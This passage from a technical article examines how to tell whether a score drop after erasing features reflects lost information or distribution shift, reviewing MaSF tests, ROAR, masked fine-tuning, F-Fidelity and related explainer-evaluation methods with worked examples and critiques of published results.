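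4. Compare that result with the validation texts' results to get one p-value per layer.
5. Combine the layers by Fisher's method, which computes −2 Σ ln p, and compare the sum with the validation texts' sums to get one p-value for the erased text.

A small final p-value means that few validation texts produced such unusual activations.

Simes's method is good at detecting a few extreme values. For a layer with four units whose p-values are 0.004, 0.20, 0.30 and 0.45, it gives 0.004 × 4 = 0.016. Fisher's method is better at adding up moderate evidence. Three layers with p-values of 0.10 give a sum of about 13.8, which would give a p-value of 0.03 if the layers were independent. Layers of the same network are not independent, so MaSF uses the validation texts in step 5 instead of the textbook formula. Haroush and colleagues tried eight combinations of these operations, and this combination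 detected the most foreign images.

The validation texts must not be used in training the model. Otherwise, the model's activations on them may differ systematically from its activations on new natural texts, making the false-alarm rate unreliable.

### Results on 16 text datasets

Madsen and colleagues applied the test to RoBERTa classifiers on 16 datasets, which included film reviews, medical records and questions about short stories. They trained some classifiers normally and others partly on randomly masked texts (masked fine-tuning, which the next section covers). They then masked each test text in steps of 10%, choosing the words that an explainer ranked highest and recalculating the ranking after each step. They repeated this for each explainer, because masking the most important words may produce out-of-distribution inputs even for a model trained on random masks. They combined the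 p-values of all the test texts using Simes's method.

Only the models trained on masked texts passed consistently, except on BoolQ, where the ordinary models also passed. Madsen and colleagues suspect that BoolQ's 7,542 training examples were too few to make the model forget what it had learned about masks in pretraining. But five of the other datasets have smaller training sets, and Madsen and colleagues don't discuss a similar exception for any of them, so there may be another reason.

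On a few datasets, including bAbI-2, a set of artificial questions about stories, the test rejected even the models trained on masked texts once every word was masked. Yet those models did at least as well as always guessing the most common answer, which is a reasonable standard when the story is missing. Madsen and colleagues attribute the rejections to the test, because the validation set contained very few texts with nearly everything masked. Both results could also be correct, since a model can have unusual activations and still give a sensible answer. MaSF doesn't measure whether the answer is sensible, and Madsen and colleagues recommend reading it together with the model's performance.

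### What a p-value from MaSF can establish

A non-significant result doesn't prove that the erased inputs are familiar. Familiarity is the null hypothesis, and the test may just have been too weak to reject it. Haroush and colleagues' results with a ResNet-34 show how much the test's strength varies. The table gives the share of foreign images that each method detected when it also flagged 5% of familiar ones. Maximum softmax probability is the confidence check described below.

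| Trained on | Foreign images | MaSF | Maximum softmax probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | House numbers | 99.0% | 27.8% |
| CIFAR-100 | House numbers | 89.7% | 15.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 32.4% | 33.7% |
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | 5.7% | 17.6% |

In the first row, a non-significant result is 95 times as likely for a familiar image as for a foreign one (95% against 1%), so it is strong evidence of familiarity. In the last row, the probabilities are 95% and 94.3%, so the result is almost no evidence either way. A long review with one masked word is probably closer to the last row, because Step 1 keeps only each unit's highest activation across the review. A single mask in 300 words affects a unit's record only if it changes that maximum.

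Combining a whole test set into one p-value can hide a large minority of unusual texts. In Haroush and colleagues' version, the smallest possible p-value with n validation inputs is about 1/(n + 1). CB, the smallest of the 16 text datasets, has 50 validation texts and 56 test texts. If each validation text counts once, no test text can have a p-value below 1/51, and Simes's method multiplies the smallest of the 56 p-values by 56. At the 5% level, the method can reject the null hypothesis only if at least 22 of the 56 texts have p-values below 0.05. The evaluator should therefore also report the share of erased texts with p-values below 0.05, which should be about 5% if they are no more unusual than natural texts.

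The validation set determines which inputs the test treats as typical. Madsen and colleagues mask the validation texts in the same way as the training texts, which suits their question of whether the test inputs match the training data. But if an evaluator did this for an ordinary classifier, masked reviews would look typical even if the classifier's score collapsed on every one of them, because the test would compare them with validation texts on which the score had also collapsed. The validation texts should therefore be unmasked when the aim is to diagnose a score drop in an ordinary classifier.

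When the validation texts are natural, lost information alone shouldn't usually cause the check to reject an erased input. A review whose praise has been erased should resemble the many lukewarm reviews in the validation set. Checks that compare the erased review only with its original lack this advantage. The comparison requires pooling the validation texts of all classes, as Madsen and colleagues' algorithm does. Haroush and colleagues instead compare each input only with validation inputs from its predicted class.

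A significant result doesn't prove that shift lowered the score, either. A mask token can change the early layers' activations without affecting the later layers, and MaSF gives every layer equal weight. Because the model computes its score from the last few layers, the evaluator should look at those layers' p-values separately. This test is weaker, however. In Haroush and colleagues' experiments, the best single layer near the output detected 64.7% of foreign images on average, compared with 96.4% for all layers together.

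### Why confidence is a poor guide

A classifier usually produces a raw score z for each class and converts these scores to probabilities with the softmax function, which divides each class's exp(z) by the sum of exp(z) over all classes. The largest of these probabilities is the maximum softmax probability. A low value can signal an unfamiliar input, because networks tend to be less confident about such inputs, and using it this way requires no extra training.

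The tendency is weak. On the 18 combinations of network and datasets in Haroush and colleagues' main benchmark, this check detected an average of 46.7% of foreign images, ranging from 15% to about 80%. In another test, a network trained on CIFAR-100 was given images of pure random noise. The confidence check detected none of them, while MaSF detected all of them. The confidence check's AUROC was 0.367, so the network was usually more confident about noise than about real photographs.

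Part of the reason is that softmax depends only on the differences between the raw scores. Raw scores of 9 and 6 give probabilities of 0.95 and 0.05, and so do scores of 2 and −1. Low raw scores for every class may indicate that the network recognises nothing in the image, but softmax discards that information.

A check based on the model's highest class probability can also fail because the fill used for erasure can be strong evidence for another class. Suppose a classifier gives a photograph a 0.90 probability of showing a dog. After the evaluator greys out some squares, it gives "jigsaw puzzle" 0.95 and "dog" 0.02. The highest probability has risen from 0.90 to 0.95, so the damaged photograph counts as more familiar than the original, even though most of the 0.88 drop for "dog" may come from the grey squares themselves.

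Low confidence can also be the correct response to lost evidence. In the film review, the model assigns the natural sentence with "uneven" a 0.58 probability of being positive, because the sentence is lukewarm. It assigns the masked sentence a 0.40 probability of being positive, and so a 0.60 probability of being negative. The model is therefore slightly more confident about the masked sentence than the natural one, even though the masked sentence has a shift component of 0.30.

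### Training copies with different random seeds

Hase and colleagues argue that a model's output on unfamiliar inputs depends heavily on its random seed. To check for this, the evaluator can train several copies of the model that differ only in their seed, then run them all on the original inputs, the erased inputs and natural fills. If the copies agree on natural inputs but disagree on erased ones, training hasn't determined how the model responds to the replacement.

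Here are invented scores for five copies of the film-review classifier, the first of which is the one under evaluation:

| Copy | Original | Mean over natural fills | Masked | Total drop | Information | Shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| 2 | 0.91 | 0.73 | 0.75 | 0.16 | 0.18 | −0.02 |
| 3 | 0.89 | 0.68 | 0.62 | 0.27 | 0.21 | 0.06 |
| 4 | 0.92 | 0.71 | 0.28 | 0.64 | 0.21 | 0.43 |
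| 5 | 0.88 | 0.68 | 0.85 | 0.03 | 0.20 | −0.17 |

The copies' scores have a standard deviation of about 0.02 on the original review and 0.24 on the masked one. The total drop ranges from 0.03 to 0.64, while the information component stays close to 0.20. An evaluator could tell from the masked scores alone that a drop of 0.50 was partly due to chance variation in training.

We can't infer the evaluated copy's shift component from the scatter across copies. If copy 1 had scored the masked review 0.70, its shift component would be zero, however much the other copies' scores differed. The average over copies is also a poor estimate, because the average shift here is 0.12 and the evaluated copy's is 0.30.

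Scores vary somewhat between seeds even without distribution shift. Suppose the seed moves the log-odds of every prediction up or down by 0.5. A score of 0.90 then varies between 0.85 and 0.94, while a score of 0.50 varies between 0.38 and 0.62. Losing evidence moves the score towards 0.5, where the same variation in log-odds produces a range of scores more than twice as wide. The evaluator should therefore compare log-odds instead of scores. The evaluator should also compare the masked review with individual natural fills, because the mean over fills is too stable for a fair comparison.

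Agreement between copies is also weak evidence that erased inputs are familiar to the model. The copies share an architecture and training data, so they may all misclassify an image with grey squares as a jigsaw puzzle. Copies of a fine-tuned language model usually share their pretraining as well, and differ only in the new final layer and the order of the examples. They therefore all start with whatever the model learned about mask tokens during pretraining.

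The copies also have to agree on natural inputs; otherwise, their disagreement on masked inputs can't be attributed to the masks. Madsen and colleagues trained five copies of each classifier. On CB, which has only 200 training examples, the smaller RoBERTa model had an average F1 of 65% on natural texts, with a 95% confidence interval from about 17% to 83%.

Madsen and colleagues also report how much faithfulness scores varied between seeds for models trained on masked texts. On SST-2, a set of sentences from film reviews, the most common erasure-based explainer scored 51.6, with a confidence interval from 50.7 to 53.0. The average score was therefore similar across seeds, though scores for individual texts could still have varied widely. Madsen and colleagues give no matching figure for ordinary models because they considered the measurement invalid for them.

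The main obstacle is training time. On one data-centre GPU, fine-tuning the smaller RoBERTa model took them 1 hour 19 minutes on SST-2 and 6 hours 39 minutes on MNLI, a much larger dataset. Training five copies would take about 7 hours on SST-2 and 33 hours on MNLI. Their MaSF tests on SST-2 took nine minutes per trained model, not counting the time to compute the explanations. Five copies also give only a rough estimate of how much the log-odds vary between copies on a single input. If the log-odds are normally distributed, the 95% interval for the true standard deviation runs from 0.6 to 2.9 times the measured one.

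### Multiplying the deletion curve by an inlier score

Qiu, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Resisting Out-of-Distribution Data Problem in Perturbation of XAI*, try to correct the deletion curve for shift. They give each erased image an inlier score s between 0 and 1, meant to approximate the probability that the image comes from the original distribution:

s = [h(erased) − h(grey)] / [h(original) − h(grey)],

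with results outside that range set to 0 or 1. Here h measures how closely an image's features match those of the best-matching class. The original image always gets 1 and a fully grey one always gets 0.

The features come from G-ODIN, a separate network trained on the same photographs to recognise foreign images. An erased image therefore gets the same inlier score s whether the evaluated classifier is a ResNet-50 or a VGG-16 (an older image classifier), however differently the two respond to it.

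The corrected metric multiplies the classifier's probability by s at every point on the deletion curve and takes the area under the resulting curve. Qiu and colleagues want overconfident predictions about strange images to count for less. They cite an earlier finding that a handwritten-digit classifier can label an image of random noise as a digit with 91% confidence.

But a lower deletion area counts as better, so multiplying by s improves the scores of strange-looking removals. Suppose two explainers each reduce the classifier's probability from 0.90 to 0.40. The first explainer's erased image looks natural and has s = 1, so its corrected value is 0.4 × 1 = 0.40. The second's looks strange and has s = 0.3, so its corrected value is 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.12. The second explainer scores much better, although its drop is more likely to include a large shift component.

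The correction works as intended when shift makes the score too high. In the film-review example, the second classifier scored the masked review 0.80, and the reference R was 0.70. An inlier score of 0.875 would lower 0.80 to 0.70. The first classifier scored the masked review 0.40, and the same inlier score would lower that to 0.35, farther from 0.70. The method assumes that shift always makes the model overconfident.

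The effect on results is large. RISE is an explainer that covers random parts of a photograph many times and gives more importance to the parts that were visible when the classifier's probability was high. Qiu and colleagues' version, RISE+, multiplies those probabilities by s. They modify Occlusion, which slides a covering square over the image, in a similar way. On Pascal VOC, their versions did worse on plain deletion and better on the corrected metric:

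| Change of explainer | Classifier | Plain deletion area | Corrected area |
|---|---|---|---|
| RISE to RISE+ | ResNet-50 | 0.187 to 0.212 (12.91% worse) | 0.120 to 0.083 (30.84% better) |
| RISE to RISE+ | VGG-16 | 0.106 to 0.136 (28.58% worse) | 0.072 to 0.059 (17.88% better) |
| Occlusion to Occlusion+ | ResNet-50 | 0.183 to 0.251 (37.35% worse) | 0.113 to 0.104 (7.95% better) |

The figures for Occlusion with VGG-16 must contain an error. The corrected area is 0.348 and the plain area is 0.098, but multiplying by a number no greater than 1 can't increase an area.

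Dividing the corrected area by the plain one gives the average inlier score along the curve, weighted by the classifier's probability. For ResNet-50, this average is 0.64 with RISE and 0.39 with RISE+. G-ODIN therefore gives lower inlier scores on average to the images erased using RISE+, which accounts for all of RISE+'s improvement in corrected area over RISE. If the average for RISE+ were also 0.64, its corrected area would be 0.136, worse than the 0.120 for RISE.

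This is expected from an explainer that uses the inlier score itself. RISE+ gives high importance to regions that keep s high when visible, so erasing those first makes s fall quickly. The result shows that the correction can reverse a comparison between two explainers, but not that RISE+ is better at finding what the evaluated ResNet-50 used. The plain metric doesn't prove that RISE is better either, because shift may have affected both of its areas. On ImageNet, the two metrics agreed, and RISE+ was slightly ahead on both.

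Occlusion+ has the same fault in the explanation itself. It calculates a region's importance as the original probability minus the product of the new probability and s. If covering a region leaves the classifier's probability unchanged at 0.90 but lowers s to 0.3, the region still gets an importance of 0.90 − (0.90 × 0.3) = 0.63.

Qiu and colleagues also ran a user study, in which 39 people clearly preferred the maps from RISE+. This is evidence that the maps are plausible, and the study drew its images from those on which the two methods visibly differed.

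Multiplying the drop by s, rather than multiplying the remaining probability by s, would at least keep the metric from improving when erased images look stranger. The two drops of 0.50 in the earlier example would become 0.50 and 0.15. But this would still assume that G-ODIN's score for an image indicates how much of the classifier's drop came from shift. It is safer to plot the inlier score as a separate curve next to the uncorrected deletion curve, so that readers can see when one explainer's erased images look stranger than another's.

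## Teaching the model to handle missing features and measuring again

An evaluator can train the model on erased inputs until they are familiar, then repeat the erasure test. If masking "superb" lowered the score by 0.50 before this training and by 0.21 afterwards, part of the first drop was probably distribution shift. The main doubt is that the retrained model is a different model, which may have learned to rely on different words.

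### What the training should change

Suppose the evaluator masks random words in the training reviews and keeps the labels. Many reviews then read "The acting is ___ and the plot moves quickly", and 70% of them are positive. These reviews are now identical inputs, so the usual training loss is lowest when the model gives each a 0.70 probability of being positive. If the original model's probabilities match the true label frequencies, its mean score over natural fills is also 0.70. Training has then moved the masked score to the conditional reference R, and the shift component is zero.

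This works only if the masks are placed without regard to the words. If an explainer chooses the words and masks praise more often than criticism, more than 70% of the masked reviews will be positive, and the model will learn to treat the mask itself as evidence of a positive review.

Like conditional fills, adaptation can also hide a model's reliance on a feature that has a duplicate. Suppose the toy model that reads x₁ and ignores its duplicate x₂ treats a missing input as 0. Erasing x₁ from (1, 1) lowers its output from 1 to 0. A model trained with random erasures learns to read whichever input remains, so its output doesn't drop. Both models are right on every natural input, but the adapted model's result doesn't reveal that the original model used only x₁.

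### Retraining from scratch

Hooker and colleagues proposed ROAR ("remove and retrain"), which trains networks from scratch. The evaluator computes attributions for every training and test image and replaces the top-ranked 10, 30, 50, 70 or 90% of the pixels with the average colour. The evaluator then trains a new network of the same design on the altered training images and measures its accuracy on the altered test images. With a good explainer, accuracy should fall quickly as more pixels are replaced.

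The experiments covered 18 explainers on ImageNet, Food 101 (dishes) and Birdsnap (birds), with five training runs for each altered training set, or 1,350 networks in total. For comparison, they included two rankings that don't use the model, a random one and one from a Sobel filter, which ranks pixels by how sharp the edges around them are.

Plain gradients, Integrated Gradients and guided backpropagation (a modified gradient) did no better than random ranking. SmoothGrad did worse than a single gradient map, though it takes more computation. Only SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad clearly beat random ranking. SmoothGrad-Squared averages the squared attributions over noisy copies of an image, and VarGrad takes the variance of the attributions over those copies.

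ROAR measures what a new network can learn from the remaining pixels, so its results don't by themselves show that most explainers are unfaithful. In Hooker and colleagues' artificial dataset with 16 features, retrained models lost no accuracy until the evaluator had removed all 12 features without signal. The original model probably used those 12 to subtract the common noise, but the retrained models could do that with the features that remained. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that the retrained model is not the one that produced the attributions, and that accuracy may not fall until a whole set of redundant features has been removed.

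A drop that persists after retraining is more informative, because it shows that the removed pixels held information the rest of the image couldn't replace. Even then, the original network may never have used that information. ROAR also measures accuracy only over a whole test set, so it can't diagnose the drop on a single review.

### The shape of the gap can reveal the class

If an explainer selects the left half of every cat photograph and the right half of every dog photograph for erasure, a retrained network can reach 100% accuracy by checking which half is grey. Real explainers leak the class less crudely, but erasing a dog precisely still leaves a dog-shaped patch. Retrained accuracy then stays high, and the explainer scores badly even though it found the dog. The same leak would mislead an evaluator using retraining to diagnose a score drop. It makes the drop after retraining smaller,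 so the evaluator would attribute too much of the original drop to distribution shift.

ROAD, the remedy from Rong and colleagues (2022), is the noisy linear imputation described in the discriminator section. It makes the outline of the gap harder for a network to detect. *F-Fidelity* (Zheng, Shirani and colleagues, 2025) describes ROAD as a remedy for both the leak and the computation that retraining requires.

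Imputation reduces the leak but may not eliminate it, because a network may still locate some of the filled pixels. It also leaves the pixels that were not erased unchanged, and those can leak the class too.

### Training on random erasures

Hase and colleagues avoid the problem of masks shaped by the explainer by erasing tokens at random during training. They add an erased copy of each input to every training batch, with the same label, keeping a random 5, 10, 20 or 50% of the tokens. A single model then handles both natural and erased texts, so the evaluator can test explanations of individual predictions. On six text datasets, accuracy on natural inputs fell by an average of 0.7 points.

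Before introducing this training, they compared five ways of removing random tokens from ordinary BERT and RoBERTa classifiers:

- setting the attention mask so that the model ignores the token's position;
- inserting the mask token;
- deleting the token and closing the gap;
- replacing the token's internal vector with zeros;
- averaging predictions over words that a language model proposes.

They removed 20, 50 or 80% of the tokens in two tasks, SNLI (judging whether one sentence follows from another) and SST-2, and took the loss of accuracy as a sign of how unfamiliar the inputs were. The attention mask and the mask token did best. The better of the two beat the third-best method on SNLI by up to 1.61 points for BERT and 5.48 for RoBERTa, and on SST-2 by up to 2.42 and 4.72 points. Zero vectors were up to 10.45 points worse than mask tokens for BERT on SST-2, and averaging over fills was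 regularly more than 10 points worse than the best method.

The poor result for averaged fills doesn't show that they are the most unfamiliar replacement. A fluent fill can change whether one sentence follows from another, and then the original label is wrong. The comparison was also uneven, because the other four methods used a majority vote over ten random removals of each input, while averaged fills required so much computation that they used only one.

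Hase and colleagues then repeated the comparison with BERT classifiers trained on erased SNLI inputs, again leaving out the averaged fills because they require too much computation. Accuracy on erased inputs rose by up to 22.9 points, and the differences between the four remaining methods almost disappeared. The difference they single out was 2.23 points, between the attention mask and zero vectors with 80% of tokens removed. All four methods remove the same words, so a model that handles erased inputs properly should do about equally well with each. The result is therefore good evidence that the earlier differences came from distribution shift.

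They also report comprehensiveness for ordinary and adapted BERT models, here in percentage points of probability:

| Dataset | LIME, ordinary | LIME, adapted | Integrated Gradients, ordinary | Integrated Gradients, adapted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 82.18 | 75.34 | 34.01 | 43.22 |
| BoolQ | 52.02 | 36.25 | 16.80 | 12.20 |
| Evidence Inference | 47.60 | 33.97 | 26.51 | 20.87 |
| FEVER | 33.86 | 22.06 | 17.81 | 13.69 |
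| MultiRC | 39.75 | 28.57 | 15.53 | 11.84 |

LIME's drop shrank by 8% to 35%. We can't treat those percentages as the share of the drop due to shift, because each explainer produced new explanations for the adapted models, so the erased words may differ. A change in the erased words could also be why the drop for Integrated Gradients grew on SNLI.

The training also didn't match this test very well. Training removed at least half of each erased text, while comprehensiveness removes 5, 10, 20 and 50%. Most of the test inputs were therefore less damaged than any of the erased training texts, though more damaged than the natural ones.

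Shift can also make the drop smaller, as it apparently did for sufficiency, which keeps the same shares of words as the training did. On SNLI, a search that tried many random selections of words and kept the best found some on which the ordinary models were slightly more confident than on the full text (a drop of −1.54 points). With the adapted models, the drop was 15.38 points, apparently because the ordinary models had been overconfident about fragments. An evaluator should look for a change in either direction, since a larger drop after adaptation may mean that shift was hiding lost information.

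### Masking half of every batch

Madsen and colleagues' version, masked fine-tuning, covers every amount of erasure. They leave half of each batch untouched. For each text in the other half, they draw a masking rate between 0 and 100% and mask that share of its tokens at random. The validation set contains a masked and an unmasked copy of each text, so early stopping takes both into account.

They compared this with ordinary fine-tuning and with masking every training text, using RoBERTa on 16 datasets. Masking the whole batch reduced performance on natural texts and often made training unstable, while masking half of it caused no loss. The half-masked version sometimes needed about twice as many epochs (passes through the training data). The larger RoBERTa also failed to converge in up to three of five runs on some of the artificial bAbI tasks.

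With every token masked, the ordinary models did worse than always guessing the most common class, while the models trained on masks matched that baseline. Training on masks also addresses the problem that f(mask) is an arbitrary constant in the single-word sentiment classifier. If half the words in the training dictionary are positive, masked fine-tuning trains f(mask) toward 0.50, whatever the random seed.

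The random training masks still differ from an explainer's selections because they rarely form long runs unless nearly the whole text is masked. An evaluator could add runs of adjacent masks to the training data, in addition to running the MaSF test on texts masked by the explainer.

Masked fine-tuning largely removes the main doubt for someone who hasn't deployed a model yet, because the adapted model is the one they will use. But an evaluator who wants to know why an existing model's score fell still has to compare that model with the adapted one. For the "before" measurement, they would need faithfulness scores for ordinary fine-tuning, which Madsen and colleagues don't report.

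Madsen and colleagues compare their scores with those from an earlier version of ROAR that recomputes the explanation after each removal. The score is the area between the random and explained curves, as a percentage of the area for an explanation that reaches fully masked performance immediately. On SST-2, Integrated Gradients, ranked by absolute value, scored 45.3 with masked fine-tuning and 32.9 with retraining. On bAbI-2, it scored 98.3 with masked fine-tuning and 42.0 with retraining. Leakage during retraining would produce a gap in this direction, but Madsen and colleagues warn that the comparison is imperfect because the models also differ.

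### One fine-tuned model for every explainer

Zheng and colleagues fine-tune a copy of the model on randomly masked inputs, without using an explainer, and then evaluate every explainer with that same copy. This takes less compute than ROAR and prevents the copy from learning class information from the masks. Their metric, F-Fidelity, is the original accuracy minus the accuracy after erasure.

The test erases only a random part of the explanation and never masks more than fine-tuning did. If fine-tuning masked up to 10% of an image with 1,000 patches, the limit is 100 patches. If the explanation covers 300 patches and the plan is to remove half, the test would erase 100 patches instead of 150. The limit controls how many patches are missing but not where they are, so 100 patches from the same dog are still more clustered than 100 random ones.

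To test the metric, they took an explainer they considered good and added increasing amounts of noise to its attributions. This gave six versions with a presumed order of quality, and they checked whether each metric recovered that order. The table shows rank correlations for removing important features from images given to a ResNet, with the published signs reversed so that 1 is perfect. R-Fidelity uses the same partial removal without fine-tuning or the limit.

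| Images and starting explainer | Plain removal | ROAR | R-Fidelity | F-Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, SmoothGrad-Squared | 0.68 | 0.66 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| CIFAR-100, Grad-CAM | −0.81 | −0.99 | −0.20 | 0.60 |
| Tiny ImageNet, SmoothGrad-Squared | 0.69 | 0.83 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Tiny ImageNet, Grad-CAM | 0.97 | −0.63 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

ROAR ranked the Grad-CAM versions for CIFAR-100 in nearly reverse order, with the noisiest near the top. Mask shape could explain this, since Grad-CAM selects compact regions and the noise scatters them. F-Fidelity did much better, but R-Fidelity was already perfect in three of the four rows, so most of the improvement over plain removal in those rows didn't require adapting the model. Fine-tuning may have helped in the Grad-CAM row for CIFAR-100, but the limit on removal also changed.

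On text, all the metrics that Zheng and colleagues tried, including plain removal, recovered the order nearly perfectly. They conclude that language models are fairly robust to missing tokens, and suggest measuring accuracy under increasing amounts of random masking to decide whether fine-tuning is necessary. Testing robustness first is sensible, but a perfect ranking is weak evidence that the shift is small, because masks that lower the score by 0.30 for all six versions don't change the order. Hase and colleagues' gain of up to 22.9 points suggests that shift can be large in text classifiers too.

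### Features with negative attributions

An attribution can be negative when a feature counts against the predicted class. If the evaluator removes features from the highest score down, the strongly negative ones are removed last. *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation Under the Retraining Scheme* (Cai, Ardoin and colleagues, 2026) argues that these remaining features leak the label during retraining.

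Suppose a dataset has 100 photographs each of boats, birds and dogs. Water appears in 60 of the boat photographs, 40 of the bird photographs and none of the dog photographs. Water counts towards "boat" and against "bird", so removing the highest-ranked features erases it from the boat photographs and leaves it in the bird photographs. Before removal, 40% of the photographs with water showed a bird. Afterwards all of them do, and a retrained network can learn this. The information that water gives about whether a photograph shows a bird rises from 0.01 to 0.24 bits.

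Cai and colleagues state this increase as a theorem, but it doesn't always hold. Although the leak is real, its size depends on the data. If water appears in all 100 boat photographs and only five bird photographs, removal leaves water in just five pictures, so its information about "bird" falls from 0.17 to 0.03 bits. The proof, in the longer version of the paper, *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation under the Retraining Scheme* (2025), uses a first-order approximation that becomes inaccurate when many images lose the shared feature.

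Part of the right object can also have a negative attribution score. Suppose the raw scores for "dog" and "wolf" are 2 and 1 when an ear is hidden, and both are 2.5 when it is visible. The ear raises the raw score for "dog" but lowers its probability from 0.73 to 0.50, so the ear's attribution for that probability is negative. Removing the highest-ranked pixels may therefore leave a recognisable piece of the dog.

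One remedy is to rank features by the absolute value of their attributions. The sign of the scores may help explain Hooker and colleagues' results, because SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad never produce negative scores. It can't be the whole reason, since their 18 explainers included other squared estimates and they name only those two kinds as better than random.

The other remedy is to keep the highest-ranked features and remove the rest, so that good explanations produce high accuracy. Cai and colleagues compared the two directions by fully retraining networks on digits (MNIST) and small photographs (CIFAR-10 and STL-10), with 90% of each image removed. These are the accuracies for Integrated Gradients:

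| Dataset | Random 10% kept | Lowest-ranked 10% kept | Highest-ranked 10% kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 78.62% | 97.02% | 98.99% |
| CIFAR-10 | 63.34% | 79.54% | 83.86% |
| STL-10 | 60.19% | 60.66% | 71.99% |

The middle column is ROAR, where accuracy above random counts as failure. Integrated Gradients fails on all three datasets there and succeeds on all three when the evaluator keeps its top features. The gain from keeping the highest-ranked pixels instead of the lowest-ranked is 1.97, 4.32 and 11.33 points. (A caption in the paper gives a difference of over 20%, which none of these figures matches.)

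Keeping features doesn't stop leakage through the mask, however. If the positions of the retained pixels trace the digit, a retrained network can identify the digit from those positions. Leakage therefore helps an explainer when the evaluator keeps its top features, whereas it hurts the explainer when the evaluator removes them. This may partly explain why the 98.99% on MNIST is almost equal to the original network's 99.04%.

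### Adapting only the final layer

To stay closer to the original model, Cai and colleagues also fine-tune only the classification head, the final layer that turns the network's internal features into class scores. They use a tenth of the data and a tenth of the epochs, which makes this 100 times as fast as full retraining.

The results for random removal show what the restriction costs. Each row uses the same kind of erased input, with 90% of the pixels removed at random, and only the adaptation changes:

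| Dataset | Natural images, original network | Full retraining | Fine-tuning all layers | Fine-tuning the head |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 99.04% | 78.62% | 55.95% | 32.87% |
| CIFAR-10 | 94.43% | 63.34% | 42.17% | 19.12% |
| STL-10 | 80.91% | 60.19% | 33.86% | 15.30% |

Full retraining shows that the remaining pixels support an accuracy of at least 60 to 79%. Adapting only the head gave 15 to 33%. Some of the difference comes from the smaller training sets and shorter training, but much of it is probably shift that the final layer can't correct because the earlier layers still process the damaged image badly. ResNet-50 shows a similar gap on ImageNet with 90% of pixels removed at random, where head-only fine-tuning gave 12.98% and Hooker and colleagues' fully retrained networks reached 63.53%. A drop that remains after head-only fine-tuning is therefore weak evidence of lost information.

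Cai and colleagues combine both remedies in a single score. In one test they keep the highest-ranked features, and in the other they remove the features with the largest attributions of either sign. They fine-tune the model's head each time, and the score is the area between the two accuracy curves. On ImageNet, Integrated Gradients scored 21.50 for ResNet-50 but only 3.31 for Swin-T, a vision transformer. A version of Integrated Gradients averaged over noisy inputs scored about 30 for both models.

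They defend the new tests partly by pointing out that Integrated Gradients ranks first in the small experiments, as its theory led them to expect. This argument is somewhat circular. Integrated Gradients starts from the same baseline image that the test uses as a fill, which favours it. When it did badly on Swin-T, they blamed the explainer rather than the test. They may be right, but they can't use agreement with theory to validate the test if they never count disagreement against it.

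### A before-and-after comparison

In an invented example with the film-review classifier, the evaluator uses an explainer on the original model to choose one word in each of 2,000 held-out reviews, then masks those words for every model. The evaluator fine-tunes one copy of the model with masks and another for the same amount without them, because further training alone may change the score drop. The evaluator saves both copies at several points during training and picks versions whose accuracy on unmasked reviews matches the original's.

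| | Original | Extra training, no masks | Masked fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on natural reviews | 93.0% | 93.1% | 92.9% |
| Mean score, natural reviews | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.89 |
| Mean score, natural fills | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Mean score, chosen word masked | 0.40 | 0.42 | 0.68 |
| Score drop | 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.21 |
| Drop when a random word is masked | 0.33 | 0.31 | 0.04 |

Masked fine-tuning shrank the drop by 0.29, while extra training without masks shrank it by only 0.02. Splitting each model's drop into its information and shift components gives

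shrinkage = [I(original) − I(adapted)] + [S(original) − S(adapted)].

With natural fills, the information component is 0.20 for the original model and 0.19 for the adapted model, while the shift component falls from 0.30 to 0.02. Nearly all of the shrinkage in the score drop therefore comes from shift, and both models rely on the chosen words about equally.

Matching accuracy alone wouldn't have established that. Suppose another adapted model also has 93% accuracy, but scores 0.90 on natural reviews, 0.85 with natural fills and 0.84 with masks. Its drop from masking is only 0.06, which is 0.44 smaller than the original model's. But part of that reduction comes from the information component, which fell from 0.20 to 0.05 because the adapted model learned to get the same evidence from other words. An evaluator who attributed the whole 0.44 to shift would overstate the original model's shift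 component by 0.14.

The score drop exceeds the drop from random removal by 0.17 for all three models in the table. An evaluator who only wanted to show that the explanation beats chance would have reached the same conclusion without adapting the model.

Adapting the model gives a second estimate of the split, one that doesn't depend on the language model that proposed the natural fills. The adapted model's masked score of 0.68 is close to the original model's mean over fills, 0.70, and a biased set of fills would be unlikely to match it. Both estimates can still miss a feature that has a duplicate elsewhere in the input.

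For a smaller drop to count as evidence of shift, the evaluator should report:

- accuracy on natural inputs before and after, and how often the two models predict the same class;
- mean scores on natural inputs, since a model that becomes less confident about everything will show smaller drops;
- drops for the same erased features, chosen before adaptation;
- the random-removal baseline for each model;
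- results for a copy with equal extra training and no erasures;
- how the training erasures were chosen, with their amounts and shapes, and whether the test erasures resemble them;
- the effect of natural edits to the chosen features on both models, as a check that reliance hasn't moved;
- the variation over several adaptation runs.

If the drop doesn't shrink, the evaluator should check that the adaptation worked before attributing the drop to lost information. If the adapted classifier still does worse on fully masked texts than always guessing the most common class would, it hasn't learned to handle masks, and the unchanged drop is little evidence of the cause.

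## Testing the checks on models whose reliance is known

Each check has a plausible argument behind it, but researchers can't verify its result on an ordinary classifier because nobody knows which words the classifier used. They can instead build models whose reliance they know in advance, run the check on them, and count how often it is right.

### Forcing a model to use a planted feature

A model may ignore a planted feature even if it correlates with the label, so planting one isn't enough to know what the model relies on. In *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021) re-examined an earlier dataset of dogs and birds in which the background perfectly correlated with the animal. They found that a model trained on these pictures could reach high accuracy from the background alone, the animal alone, or both, although the dataset's creators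 had taken the background to be the true explanation.

Their own method weakens the other evidence a model could use to predict the label. With two classes, they keep each label with probability r and flip it otherwise. They then alter the images according to the new labels, for example by adding a watermark to every positive image. A model that ignores the watermark has an expected accuracy of at most max(r, 1 − r). At r = 0.5 that limit is 50%, so a model with 95% accuracy must be using the watermark.

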